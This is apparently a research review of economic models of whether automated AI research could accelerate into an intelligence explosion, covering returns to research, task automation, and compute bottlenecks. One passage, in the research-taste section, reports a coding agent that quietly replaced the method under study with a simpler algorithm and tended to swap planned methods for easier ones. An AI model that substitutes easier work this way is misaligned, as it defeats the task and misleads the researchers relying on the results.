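Most of the central estimates of r for software are at or above 1, but most of the ranges include values both above and below 1. The estimates are not all independent, because several rely on the same estimates of efficiency growth or on one another. The table gives some reason to think that r is higher for AI software than for the economy as a whole, but it doesn't establish that r is above 1.

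### Who counts as a researcher

The measure of research effort is probably the weakest part of these estimates. Language models rely on residual connections, a design that came from computer vision, so a count of only language researchers leaves out people whose work made the models possible. But including everyone in computer vision would add many people who contributed nothing to language models.

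The choice of which researchers to count matters because narrow groups in a new field grow faster than broad ones. Suppose efficiency triples each year. Counting only the staff of the leading companies, whose number also triples, gives an r of 1. Counting a wider community that grows 30 per cent a year gives an r of about 4. Bloom's team had the same problem when they considered studying the falling price of light. They gave up because electric generators, compact fluorescent bulbs and LEDs had all contributed to the fall, and they couldn't work out whose research to count.

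Even for the economy as a whole, when Erdil and colleagues reanalysed Bloom's data, they couldn't reject the hypothesis that the number of researchers had no effect on productivity. Productivity and research effort had risen so closely together that 66 years of data were worth only about three independent observations for estimating λ and β separately. Most economists believe that more researchers made the economy more productive, but that belief has to rest mainly on other grounds. The chess data do show an effect, but the input there is the number of tests, which depends on computing power as well as people. The r of 0.83 for tests may therefore be a poor guide to what happens when a company adds researchers without adding computing power.

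Headcounts also treat all staff as equal, although many do no research and the latest recruit to a fast-growing company may contribute less than the average employee. Nor do they include the AI systems that already help with research. Cunningham and colleagues cite OpenAI's statement of July 2026 that the share of its research compute devoted to internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. They leave these agents out of their calculation because they don't know how much OpenAI spends on them, and they suspect this is still small compared with spending on people and experiments. If the spending is large, research effort is growing faster than they assume, and the same growth in efficiency implies a lower r.

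### Growth that speeds up or slows down

Dividing the growth rate of efficiency by the growth rate of research effort gives the true r only if efficiency grew at a constant rate. In Jones's model, the growth rate of efficiency itself changes at a rate equal to λ times the growth rate of research effort, minus β times the growth rate of efficiency. Cunningham and colleagues show that the true r is therefore higher than the division gives if efficiency growth was speeding up, because the first term was larger, and lower if it was slowing down.

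Stockfish fits the second case. With an r of 0.83 and tests growing 23 per cent a year, its efficiency should eventually grow about 19 per cent a year. The actual rate was 55 per cent, so the fitted model implies that Stockfish was still benefiting from early, easier gains and that its progress should slow.

Language models may fit the first case. If reasoning models raised the growth rate of efficiency because companies had put more effort into research, estimates of r that assume a constant rate are too low. But the speed-up could have come from one lucky discovery or from larger computers, and then it would be little evidence about r. Most studies can't distinguish these possibilities because they have only an average growth rate for the whole period.

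More elaborate statistics don't remove the difficulty. When Erdil and colleagues had only a single rate of improvement, their prior assumptions made steady growth the typical case. Their estimate for computer vision, 1.44, is almost identical to the 1.45 that simple division gives. Progress may also cause research effort to grow, since people join a field when it looks promising. They looked for a variable that would let them correct for this in the chess data but didn't find a suitable one.

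### Why r has to fall

The worked example holds r constant, but r can't stay constant forever. There must be a best possible piece of software for a given set of chips, and once it is reached, more research achieves nothing and r is zero. Forethought sees no good reason to think this limit lies just beyond the first systems that can automate AI research. It adds that the sooner such systems arrive, the more likely it is that r will still be above 1 when they do.

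Past estimates of the returns to research may also be too high if hardware is fixed. As computing power grew, researchers could try methods that had been useless at smaller scales, which kept giving them new easy discoveries. With a fixed stock of chips, they would run out of these.

Progress can stay fast for some time after r falls below 1. If r is 2 for the first five doublings in the worked example and then drops to 0.8, the first five take 17 months. The next takes about six weeks, and each one after that takes 19 per cent longer than the one before. Nine more doublings would pass before one again took six months, as the first did. By then, efficiency would have risen more than 16,000-fold. How long r stays above 1 may therefore matter as much as whether it starts above 1.

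A single value of r may also not describe the whole process. Jones's equation assumes that every doubling of efficiency multiplies the difficulty of further progress by the same factor. Forethought's evidence for this assumption is mostly indirect. In industries such as aircraft and solar panels, costs have fallen by a roughly constant percentage with each doubling of cumulative production, but those gains came partly from manufacturing experience. Forethought accepts that an error in this assumption could overturn its analysis.

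### A crowd of beginners

Going from Jones's equation to the threshold required assuming that twice the efficiency means twice the research labour, which may not be true. The studies above mostly measure how much less compute a company needs to *train* a model, but the number of AI researchers it can employ depends on the compute needed to *run* one. For image recognition, training and running efficiency improved at nearly the same pace, doubling every 16 and 15 months respectively. For language models, Forethought assumes that both double about every six months, a compromise between a slower estimate for training and a faster one for running costs. The faster estimate includes some savings from cheaper hardware and lower profit margins.

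A more basic objection is that research labour depends on the ability of researchers as well as their number. Tadepalli illustrates this with Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. Jones's equation implies that enough first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Radford, which seems implausible. If that implication is wrong, running more copies of a mediocre AI researcher will at some point stop helping, whatever the value of r. Tadepalli's model therefore includes a separate condition for capability. For efficiency alone, he estimates the returns at 1.07, with a range of 0.45 to 2.52, which again falls on both sides of the threshold.

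The objection also limits what tests on current systems can show. *An apple picking model for AI R&D* argues that AI agents that can do only part of the research process will run into diminishing returns, even if a later system that could do all of it would not. Experiments in the next year or two could therefore find a low r for AI researchers without ruling out an explosion later. A high r measured when people did the research also doesn't show that copies of a model could have achieved the same returns.

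Cunningham and colleagues multiply r by two other elasticities, the effect of efficiency on AI capability and the effect of capability on research effort, instead of assuming that labour rises in step with efficiency. Acceleration requires the product of all three to exceed 1. If AI does only a small part of the work, a one per cent gain in efficiency may add much less than one per cent to research effort, and even an r of 2 would not be enough. The simple threshold is the special case in which the other two elasticities multiply to 1.

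### The threshold as a reproduction number

Epidemiologists describe the spread of a disease by its reproduction number, the average number of people each patient infects. An outbreak grows if this number is above 1 and dies out if it is below. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) defines a similar "recursive reproduction number" for AI research. Burtsev takes the amount by which a small gain in AI's research ability raises the productivity of later research, multiplies it by the fraction of the benefit that survives testing and reaches the next system, and divides by the rate at which further progress gets harder.

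The reproduction number is closely related to r. If capability is the logarithm of efficiency, and the benefit arrives without delay or loss, then Burtsev's numerator is λ, his denominator is β, and the reproduction number equals r. Counting the share of the benefit that survives as a separate term is useful because it shows how an ordinary bottleneck can stop an explosion. If r is 1.5 but slow human review lets only half of the benefit through, the reproduction number is 0.75.

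The overall pace of research cancels out of the formula, just as δ and k do not appear in the condition that λ exceeds β. A company that hires more people or buys more chips will make faster progress but may get no closer to the threshold. Fast progress is therefore weak evidence that AI research has become self-amplifying. A process that has only just crossed the threshold would also be hard to recognise, because the amplification is very small at first.

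Even below the threshold, feedback can speed up progress considerably. In one of Burtsev's scenarios, the reproduction number never reaches 1, yet feedback cuts the time needed to get 80 per cent of the way to the model's capability limit from 96 years to 74. He chose the parameters to illustrate the mechanism and has no direct measurements of the feedback or of how quickly research gets harder, so his formula is no easier to apply than Jones's. It also requires one more unknown quantity, the surviving fraction.

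Burtsev's most useful addition is to consider companies that learn from one another. Suppose that each improvement at either of two companies leads to further improvements worth 0.7 of the original at the same company and 0.4 at the other. Each company alone has a reproduction number of 0.7, so its progress would die out, but the two together have a reproduction number of 1.1, so their progress would accelerate. Borrowing between groups, which makes research effort hard to measure, can therefore determine whether progress accelerates. An r estimated for one company may also differ from the r of the industry around it.

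## Capability and efficiency as separate requirements

AI can become more useful to researchers in two ways. A new model may do a kind of work that earlier models could not, such as finding the fault in a failed training run, or it may use less compute for work they could already do. The threshold r > 1 doesn't distinguish between the two, because Jones's equation counts all research labour in the same units.

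In *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* (2025), the economist Benjamin Jones distinguishes the share of research tasks that AI performs from its productivity at those tasks. Tadepalli based his October 2026 model on a similar distinction and derived a condition for each kind of progress.

### Research as a set of tasks

Tadepalli treats AI research as a large collection of tasks. He defines capability, α, as the share of tasks that AI can do; only people can do the rest. Efficiency, ν, is the work that one unit of compute produces on the tasks AI can do. The model includes only inference compute, so multiplying that compute by ν gives the size of the AI workforce, measured in human researchers.

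If a model writes better code at the same cost, Tadepalli counts the improvement as efficiency, though most people would call the model more capable. He treats doing a task very well as equivalent to doing it adequately at lower cost. By his definition, capability rises only when AI takes on a task that people previously had to do.

The tasks complement one another, so a surplus of one only partly makes up for a shortage of another. Tadepalli sets the elasticity of substitution between tasks, σ, at 0.61. If it were 0, the scarcest kind of work would alone determine the project's output. The table applies his formula to a company with 100 human researchers, who would produce 100 units of research without AI.

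| Share of tasks AI can do | AI workforce, in human equivalents | Research output |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1,000 | 430 |
| 50% | 100,000 | 580 |
| 90% | 1,000 | 1,100 |
| 90% | 100,000 | 21,000 |

When half of the tasks are automated, making the AI workforce a hundred times larger raises output by only about a third. People still have to do the other half, so even unlimited AI labour would raise output to no more than 590. Economists call this the Baumol effect, in which the tasks that don't improve hold back total output.

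Raising capability alone runs into a different limit, because the same compute has to cover more kinds of work. If AI learns to do 90 per cent of the tasks but its workforce stays at 1,000, output reaches 1,100, the sum of the human and AI workforces. Automating the remaining tenth would add nothing. A large gain requires increasing both the share of tasks AI can do and the size of its workforce.

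### Two conditions for acceleration

Tadepalli replaces labour in Jones's equation with this research output, R. A now stands for the general level of AI technology, and its growth rate is δR<sup>λ</sup>A<sup>−β</sup>. When A rises by one per cent, efficiency rises by η per cent and the share of human-only tasks shrinks by μ per cent.

The two limits in the table then become limits on growth. Output can't exceed the combined workforce, which eventually consists almost entirely of AI and grows in proportion to A<sup>η</sup>. Putting that into the growth rate gives A<sup>λη−β</sup>, which rises only if λη is greater than β. Output also can't exceed what the human researchers could support with unlimited AI labour, and this ceiling grows in proportion to A<sup>μ/(1−σ)</sup>. Acceleration therefore requires both of these returns to be above 1:

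efficiency returns = λη/β

capability returns = λμ/((1 − σ)β)

Long-run growth depends on the smaller of the returns to capability and the returns to efficiency, so high returns to one can't make up for low returns to the other. The returns to efficiency are the familiar r, applied to the compute needed to run AI researchers.

The human-only share never reaches zero in this model, but progress can explode if that share shrinks quickly enough. Forethought started by assuming full automation, whereas Tadepalli's version depends on how fast automation is advancing, which researchers can try to measure before automation is complete.

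### From time horizons to a share of work

Measuring α directly would require a list of every research task and a record of which ones AI can do. Anthropic has sorted its own research into 378 categories and rated how far AI has automated each, but it published only totals, so Tadepalli could not use the results and uses METR's time horizon instead.

He ranks tasks by how long a skilled person takes and assumes that AI can do every task shorter than its time horizon and none that is longer. For long tasks, he assumes a Pareto distribution, in which the share of work-hours in tasks longer than T is proportional to T<sup>−k</sup>. Each doubling of the horizon then automates the same fraction of the remaining human work. He estimates k at 1.31 from the tasks that METR timed people on, which makes that fraction about 60 per cent (1 − 2<sup>−1.31</sup> ≈ 0.60).

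In that set of tasks, 74 per cent of the hours are in tasks longer than four hours. Starting from there, the fitted curve gives:

| Time horizon | Work left to people |
|---|---|
| 4 hours | 74% |
| 8 hours | 30% |
| 16 hours | 12% |
| 32 hours | 5% |

The rest of the calibration compares growth rates, which Tadepalli expresses as continuous yearly rates, so 0.69 means doubling each year. METR's time horizon has doubled every 131 days since 2023, a rate of 1.93. He attributes 46 per cent of that to software and the rest to larger training runs. Multiplying by k gives the rate at which software alone shrinks the human-only share, about 1.16 a year.

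To reach the threshold, the share has to shrink at (1 − σ) times the growth rate of research staff. Staff at leading companies grew at a rate of 0.86 a year, or about 2.4-fold, so the required rate is about 0.34. Dividing 1.16 by the required rate, using unrounded figures, gives capability returns of 3.45.

The margin is much smaller for efficiency. Tadepalli combines four estimates into a rate of 0.92, or about 2.5-fold a year. Dividing 0.92 by 0.86 gives efficiency returns of 1.07. The last column shows the returns each estimate would give by itself.

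| Evidence | Yearly rate | Weight | Efficiency returns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falling price of running open models at a fixed score on science questions, adjusted for hardware | 1.17 | 1/2 | 1.36 |
| Compute to train language models to a fixed level | 0.99 | 1/6 | 1.15 |
| Compute to train image classifiers to a fixed level | 0.92 | 1/6 | 1.07 |
| Algorithmic gains that don't depend on the scale of training | 0.09 | 1/6 | 0.10 |

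Only the price data concern the cost of running a model, the quantity the theory requires, but they come from a small set of open models between April 2024 and November 2025. The other three are a check on them, and the lowest brings the average down considerably. The efficiency returns also depend on what counts as research effort, the denominator. If it includes experimental compute, which Tadepalli's model leaves out, research effort grows at about 1.15 and the returns fall to 0.80.

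### What 49 per cent means

Tadepalli then drew 200,000 combinations of the inputs from ranges meant to span the published evidence. Both conditions held in 49 per cent of them, only the capability condition in 37 per cent, only the efficiency condition in 7 per cent, and neither in 7 per cent. The 95 per cent intervals are wide, from 0.45 to 2.52 for the efficiency returns and from 0.60 to 8.22 for the capability returns.

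The 49 per cent figure is the share of his draws that satisfy both conditions, and he warns against reading it as the probability of an explosion. It depends on how he set the ranges. A distribution centred on 1.07 will put roughly half its draws above 1. If he had relied on the price data alone, with a similar spread, the efficiency condition would have held in about three-quarters of draws instead of 56 per cent.

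The comparison between the two conditions is more reliable, because it doesn't depend on exactly where either stands relative to 1. Efficiency returns were lower than capability returns in 80 per cent of draws. Knowing the true rate of efficiency progress would remove 45 per cent of the uncertainty about whether both conditions hold, while knowing all five other inputs would remove 24 per cent. No explosion occurred in the fifth of draws with the slowest efficiency progress, but one occurred in 85 per cent of the fastest fifth.

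However, these percentages include uncertainty about the value of k, but not about whether a Pareto curve or a ranking by length describes research at all.

### Does task length measure difficulty?

The capability returns look comfortably high at 3.45, but the evidence for k is thin. It was estimated from 15 tasks that took people more than four hours, the longest of which took 18.5 hours. METR's suite has 31 tasks estimated to take eight hours or more, but people have completed only five of them under timed conditions. Fitting the curve to all tasks over one hour gives a k of 0.52, which means that each doubling of the horizon automates only 30 per cent of the remaining work.

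With that value, the capability returns fall to about 1.4. If k stays at 1.31 but tasks can't substitute for one another at all, they fall to about 1.3. With both changes, they fall to about 0.5, and capability becomes the condition that fails.

A larger problem is that the test tasks may not resemble research. METR built its suite to measure AI systems on tasks of different lengths, so the mix of short and long tasks reflects its choices as well as how researchers spend their time. The tasks also have automatic scoring and a clearly defined scope. METR rates them for sixteen kinds of "messiness" found in real work, and the average task has about three.

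Newer results give more reason to doubt Tadepalli's curve. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. The gains are uneven across kinds of task. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, and they remain weaker at work that needs judgement than at coding. The curve cannot account for these differences because it treats length as the only thing that makes a task hard for AI.

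A research problem may need an idea that no amount of routine work would produce. The essay *The “Length” of “Horizons”* makes this objection in general terms, using the discovery of the laws of electromagnetism as its example. It questions whether a common unit of time can express every such difficulty.

Tadepalli has a partial defence, because his calibration uses only the rate at which the human share shrinks. If the true share is always three times what the curve gives, the capability returns stay the same. The defence fails if some work can't be automated however long AI's task horizons become. If 5 per cent of research always needs a person, the capability condition must eventually fail, but how soon this matters depends on σ. Research output can rise at most 20-fold if tasks can't substitute for one another, but about 2,200-fold if σ is 0.61.

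### Research taste

Research taste, the judgement of which questions are worth asking and which experiments would answer them, is the work people most often expect to remain for humans. Developers train models on coding and mathematics by rewarding correct answers, which a computer can check at once. But it may take months to find out whether a research direction was a good choice, and people may still disagree about the result.

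Trehan and Chopra (2026), in *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet*, gave a team of AI agents four machine-learning ideas to take from hypothesis to finished paper. Three attempts failed, but an experimental conference for AI-written research accepted the paper from the fourth. Trehan and Chopra list six recurring faults, including weak taste in experimental design and a tendency to replace the planned method with an easier one. In one project, training hit time limits after completing only 1 per cent of its steps, and the coding agent defeated the purpose of the experiment by replacing the new planning method under study with a simpler standard algorithm.

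They used models from 2025, and some evidence suggests that models have improved since. Cunningham and colleagues cite an Anthropic comparison of decisions in AI research, in which Claude Mythos Preview, from April 2026, beat human researchers 64 per cent of the time. Claude models released in 2025 had done so 50 per cent of the time. But the comparison tested choices of the next step in an existing project, which are easier to test than choices of project, so the result may be weak evidence of the rarest kind of judgement.

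An explosion could also be more likely than Tadepalli's model allows if AI became better than any person at choosing research directions. He would count that only as an efficiency gain on one task, but good choices would make every later experiment more valuable. He acknowledges that the model leaves out an explosion driven by such superhuman taste.

### An acceleration confined to checkable work

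The feedback loop directly requires AI to be good only at improving AI. Cunningham and colleagues therefore distinguish "narrow" capabilities, which help find better algorithms, from "broad" capabilities, which raise output in the wider economy. Only narrow capabilities appear in their condition for accelerating efficiency.

When efficiency accelerates, broad capabilities also accelerate if they keep responding to efficiency as strongly as before, but they may not if that response weakens. Suppose the total elasticity round the narrow loop is 1.2, so efficiency accelerates, but each 1 per cent gain in efficiency weakens its effect on broad capabilities by 0.3 per cent. Subtracting 0.3 from 1.2 gives 0.9, which is below the threshold of 1, so the growth of broad capabilities slows down even though algorithms improve ever faster.

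This could happen if ordinary scaling makes AI better than people at optimising algorithms, while other skills lag because no one has collected the data to train them. Cunningham and colleagues consider a narrow acceleration more likely in the near term than a broad one. They expect it to extend beyond AI research to other work with checkable answers, including software and much of mathematics. Progress could be rapid on long-standing mathematical problems but slow in messier fields.

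Capability and efficiency may not remain separate requirements. An AI system searching only for better benchmark scores might discover how to learn a new skill from a few examples, which would reduce the dependence on data that had kept the acceleration narrow.

### Growth spurts

Some parts of AI research are easier to automate than others. Cunningham and colleagues expect larger gains where checking an idea takes few resources, as in making a trained model run faster, than where it takes many, as in designing a new architecture. If training a model requires two processes and AI improves only one of them, overall progress can speed up and then stall.

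When the compute costs of the two processes add together, overall efficiency A follows the rule

1/A = 1/A<sub>1</sub> + 1/A<sub>2</sub>

where A<sub>1</sub> and A<sub>2</sub> are the efficiencies of the two processes. Suppose each process uses 50 hours of computing, and AI repeatedly doubles A<sub>2</sub> while A<sub>1</sub> stays the same.

| Improvement in A<sub>2</sub> | Total computing time | Overall improvement | Gain from the latest doubling |
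|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 hours | 1× | – |
| 2× | 75 hours | 1.33× | 33% |
| 4× | 62.5 hours | 1.60× | 20% |
| 8× | 56.3 hours | 1.78× | 11% |
| 16× | 53.1 hours | 1.88× | 6% |

However good A<sub>2</sub> becomes, the total can't fall below 50 hours, so the overall gain is at most twofold. The spurt may still satisfy the condition for self-sustaining acceleration while it lasts, because that condition depends only on the current strength of the feedback loop. A short period of accelerating progress is therefore weak evidence that the acceleration will continue for long.

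A spurt can still be large. If the process that AI improves had originally taken 99 of every 100 hours, the gain could be as much as a hundredfold. Companies would also move people and AI systems to whatever part had become the bottleneck, so the spurt would end for good only if AI couldn't help with that part.

### Picking apples

Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, apply the same concern to ideas. They picture possible improvements to an algorithm as apples on a tree. AI agents pick quickly but reach only the lower branches, while people pick slowly and reach the whole tree. If h is the share of apples within the agents' reach, the share left on the tree is

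h·e<sup>−p<sub>H</sub>x<sub>H</sub> − p<sub>A</sub>x<sub>A</sub></sup> + (1 − h)·e<sup>−p<sub>H</sub>x<sub>H</sub></sup>

x<sub>H</sub> and x<sub>A</sub> are the amounts spent on people and agents, and p<sub>H</sub> and p<sub>A</sub> are the rates at which they find apples per unit of money. The first term covers the low branches, where both can pick, and the second covers the high ones. In an illustrative case, agents can reach 40 per cent of the apples and work ten times as fast as people for the same money, with p<sub>A</sub> = 1 and p<sub>H</sub> = 0.1.

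| Budget | Picked by agents alone | Picked by people alone |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 10% |
| 3 | 38% | 26% |
| 5 | 40% | 39% |
| 10 | 40% | 63% |

At a budget of 1, agents look more than twice as good as people, but doubling the number of agents later achieves almost nothing. The best plan is to spend on agents until their returns fall to the human level, then switch to people. Each new AI model therefore brings a jump in progress, after which people continue at their old rate, whereas in the standard models better AI raises the rate of progress. Outside observers might find it hard to tell the difference, because frequent model releases would make the jumps look like a smooth curve.

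In *Expenditure horizon*, METR (2026) looked for this pattern in the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed standard as quickly as possible. Interviews with two leading contributors implied that a further 1 per cent speed-up costs about $2,500 in human labour. METR then spent more than $10,000 running agents on the problem. People became better value than agents once the budget passed a threshold, which ranged from $0 to $3,000 depending on the model. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 found no improvements that held up on retesting, while GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 found real improvements before levelling off.

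The contest's history also shows how much deeper ideas matter. In another analysis, METR (2026) classified 77 records by how deep an idea each one involved. Together, these records cut the training time from 45 minutes to 1.43. One of the deepest ideas was Muon, a new method for adjusting a model's parameters during training. It cut the time by 21 per cent, and developers of much larger models later adopted it. Two improvements from AI systems, by contrast, used standard programming techniques and saved about 1 per cent each.

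What agents can do keeps changing, however, and The Decoder, a technology news site, pointed out that METR's test left out the newer Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Opus 5. The human cost estimate is also rough. METR tested agents working alone, so the results don't measure how much agents speed up the people who use them.

Whether the jumps add up to an explosion depends on where the remaining apples are. In the version of the model that covers AI research itself, agents grow taller by eating the apples they pick. Suppose each unit of height gained brings enough new apples within reach to make the next generation 1.2 units taller. The gains are then 1, 1.2, 1.44 and so on, and progress sustains itself. If each unit adds only 0.8, the gains shrink and their total never exceeds five units.

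This is close to Tadepalli's capability condition, but the model has no equivalent of his efficiency condition because Cunningham and Shetty assume agents are plentiful. They present the model as a proof of concept and don't estimate how densely apples grow just above the agents' current reach.

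## Compute for experiments and for running AI researchers

A company with millions of AI researchers would still have to test their ideas, because nobody can reliably tell by thinking alone whether a change to a training method will help. Tests require chips, and the number of chips is fixed in a software-driven explosion. Past some point, additional researchers would only lengthen the queue for experiments. In Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Tom Davidson calls this the best objection to such an explosion, but he ends up unconvinced.

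AI researchers could use the chips better, for instance by writing faster code and stopping hopeless runs early, but this helps only until the experiments are as efficient as they can be. After that, the number of experiments a month is fixed while new ideas keep getting harder to find, so progress slows down. The objection therefore applies even if AI can do every research task as well as a person.

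### How companies divide their research compute

Epoch AI estimated that final training runs took only a tenth of OpenAI's research and development (R&D) compute in 2024. It started from investor documents seen by journalists, which listed $3 billion for training compute, $1.8 billion for inference, and $1 billion for research compute, with the research cost spread over "multiple years". Epoch AI guessed that this meant two years, so it counted $2 billion of research compute in 2024. Outsiders don't know how OpenAI separates training from research, so Epoch AI added the two to get $5 billion of R&D compute.

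It then estimated the cost of the final training runs behind released models. For GPT-4.5, it assumed 40,000 to 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips running for 90 to 165 days, at $1.50 to $3 an hour per chip. All the final runs together cost about $500 million. The other 90 per cent, often described as "experiments", also includes generating synthetic training data.

Two Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, disclosed their R&D compute spending when they listed their shares in January 2026. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) compares their spending with OpenAI's.

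| Company | Period | R&D compute spending | Share spent on final training runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |

These are shares of spending. Experiments probably account for a smaller share of the actual computation, because failed jobs, debugging and waiting between runs leave chips idle more often than in final runs.

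A company short of experimental compute would gain little by moving chips from serving customers to research. *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Downing, 2026) reports that Anthropic spent $8.9 billion on compute in the first half of 2026, most of it on R&D and less than a third on serving customers. If the rest all went to R&D, moving every customer-serving chip to research would have increased research compute by less than half, and Anthropic could have done it only once.

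Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (September 2026) proposed that AI companies report three things, including compute allocation. Anthropic estimated that AI-driven R&D used about 12 per cent of its AI R&D compute from 13 to 20 July, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). If that category includes experiments launched by AI agents, the share used to run the agents themselves is lower.

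### Researchers and experiments on the same chips

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, give a simple formula for the number of AI researchers a company can run:

number of AI researchers = A × K<sub>inf</sub> / c

K<sub>inf</sub> is the compute set aside for running AI researchers, c is the compute one AI researcher needs at the start, and A is algorithmic efficiency relative to the start. With a fixed stock of chips, a company can raise K<sub>inf</sub> only by taking chips from experiments or other uses.

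A company running millions of AI researchers would have little compute for each one's experiments. OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, according to Epoch AI. As a rough illustration, suppose a company with this budget spent half of it on experiments and half on running ten million AI researchers, which is half the number Chan and colleagues estimated for OpenAI. Each researcher would have $2,500 a year for experiments, enough for about seven weeks on a single H100 chip at $2 an hour. If 5,000 people shared the same experiment budget, each would have $5 million.

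With that compute allowance, AI researchers would have to think far more about each test than people do now. The main dispute is whether the extra thought would make up for running fewer tests.

### How far labour can replace compute

Economists usually describe such trade-offs with a production function that has a constant elasticity of substitution, or CES:

Y = [αK<sup>ρ</sup> + (1 − α)L<sup>ρ</sup>]<sup>1/ρ</sup>

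Here Y is the pace of software progress, K is experimental compute and L is research labour, all set to 1 at the start. The weight α is the percentage by which Y initially rises when K rises by one per cent. The exponent ρ equals (σ − 1)/σ, where σ is the elasticity of substitution between compute and labour. If labour becomes one per cent cheaper relative to compute, a company that minimises its costs will use σ per cent more labour per unit of compute. (The σ in Tadepalli's model concerned how well one research task can replace another, so its value of 0.61 doesn't carry over.)

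With compute fixed at 1 and equal weights, the formula becomes

Y = [½ + ½L<sup>ρ</sup>]<sup>1/ρ</sup>

If σ is below 1, ρ is negative, and L<sup>ρ</sup> shrinks towards zero as labour grows. Y therefore can't exceed 2<sup>−1/ρ</sup>. When σ is 0.5, ρ is −1 and unlimited labour can only double the pace of progress. When σ is exactly 1, the function becomes Y = √(KL), known as Cobb–Douglas, and more labour can raise the pace without limit.

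| σ | ρ | Pace with 10 times the labour | With 100 times | With 1 million times | With unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −1 | 1.8× | 2.0× | 2.0× | 2× |
| 0.71 | −0.4 | 2.4× | 3.9× | 5.6× | 5.7× |
| 0.83 | −0.2 | 2.8× | 6.0× | 24× | 32× |
| 0.91 | −0.1 | 3.0× | 7.7× | 109× | 1,024× |
| 1 | 0 | 3.2× | 10× | 1,000× | No limit |
| 2 | 0.5 | 4.3× | 30× | 250,000× | No limit |

The ceiling also depends on the weight given to compute. If ρ is −0.4, the ceiling is about 20 when that weight is 0.3 and 2.4 when it is 0.7.

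The values in the third column are close together, so σ is hard to infer from how much AI helps researchers today. Thomas Kwa, in a note published by METR (2026), guessed that overall R&D would go twice as fast once AI made researchers about 3.5 times as productive. *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) uses a formula from Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research in which progress is proportional to labour<sup>0.55</sup> × compute<sup>0.45</sup>. With compute fixed, 3.5 times the labour also gives a speedup of 2.0 under this formula, compared with 1.7 under the CES function with equal weights and a σ of 0.71. A company would need very precise measurements to tell 1.7 from 2.0, yet with a million times the labour the two formulas' results differ several hundredfold.

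σ also determines how a company should divide its chips between running AI researchers and running experiments. Suppose AI does all the research and an even split is best at first. Software then improves until each chip can run 100 times as many researchers. If σ is 1, an even split is still best. If σ is 0.5, only about 9 per cent of the chips should run researchers, because experiments have become the scarce input. If σ is 2, about 99 per cent should run researchers.

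### The argument from manufacturing

Researchers at Epoch AI based their version of the objection on the rest of the economy, where labour and capital often complement each other. They cited Oberfield and Raval (2014), who estimated σ at about 0.7 for American manufacturing. In a passage that Forethought quotes, the Epoch AI researchers wrote that a value this low would make an explosion fizzle out before software became ten times as efficient.

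Davidson couldn't tell where the tenfold figure came from, but Jones's equation gives one way to reach it. With σ at 0.7 and equal weights, unlimited labour speeds up research at most 5.7-fold, but ideas get harder to find as efficiency rises. The two effects cancel once efficiency has risen by a factor of 5.7<sup>r</sup>, and from then on progress is slower than before automation. If r is 1.2, Davidson and Houlden's central value, this happens at an eightfold gain. For any r up to about 1.3, it happens at less than a tenfold gain.

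So the argument works if factories are a good guide to AI research, but Forethought gives several reasons to doubt that they are. Studies of σ often use data in which the ratio of labour to capital varies only about twofold, whereas an explosion would raise it by many orders of magnitude. Economists adopted the CES function largely because it is mathematically convenient, and nobody has tested it over such a range. This is an equally good reason to distrust the ceiling of 5.7 and any higher ceiling from the same formula.

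Estimates of σ over longer periods tend to be higher, and a σ of 1 fits long-run economic growth well. Forethought, following Charles Jones, explains this with the example of a factory that has too many workers and too few machines. The extra workers add little at first, but over time people invent production methods that suit what they have. Forethought suggests that fast-thinking AI systems could reorganise research in days or weeks. That may be too optimistic, because they would need experiments to find out which new research methods work.

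The studies also measure the effect of hiring more workers, not of making them smarter or faster. Forethought cites a survey in which eight AI researchers estimated how much faster progress would be if every researcher were as good as the company's best employee rather than its median one. Their median answer was six times, which is above 5.7, the most that unlimited labour could achieve with a σ of 0.7 and equal weights. If the eight researchers are even roughly right, the manufacturing estimate must be wrong for AI. But they were guessing about a situation none of them had seen, and a better researcher may help partly by choosing experiments that need fewer chips, which the formula can't represent.

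Forethought also considers the ceilings implausibly low. According to Davidson, published estimates of ρ run from −1.2 to −0.15, which implies that an unlimited supply of superintelligent researchers could speed up progress by at most a factor of between 2 and 100, depending on the estimate. He finds a limit below 10 implausible and one below 30 somewhat implausible, because such researchers could design better experiments, run them at smaller scales, and optimise every part of the system. He concludes that ρ is most likely between −0.2 and 0. His view draws on conversations with AI researchers, but it is still an intuition about the quantity in dispute, and he acknowledges that a sceptic could accept a low ceiling.

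In his most extreme example, enough AI researchers could do an experiment's arithmetic in their heads, so labour can in principle replace compute entirely. He grants that this isn't practical. It also wouldn't save compute on a fixed stock of chips, because the AI researchers doing the arithmetic would use far more than the experiment.

### The threshold with compute fixed

Whitfill and Wu put the CES function into Jones's equation in place of research labour, assume that AI can fully replace human researchers, and hold compute fixed. The condition for lasting acceleration then depends on σ.

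| Substitution between compute and labour | Condition for lasting acceleration |
|---|---|
| σ below 1 | β below 0: ideas must get easier to find |
| σ equal to 1 | r above 1/(1 − α), or 2 with equal weights |
| σ above 1 | r above 1 |

When σ is below 1, research effort eventually approaches a ceiling, no matter how many researchers are added. Growth can then keep speeding up only if each discovery makes the next one easier. But if that were the case, a constant number of human researchers could have produced an explosion without any AI, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible.

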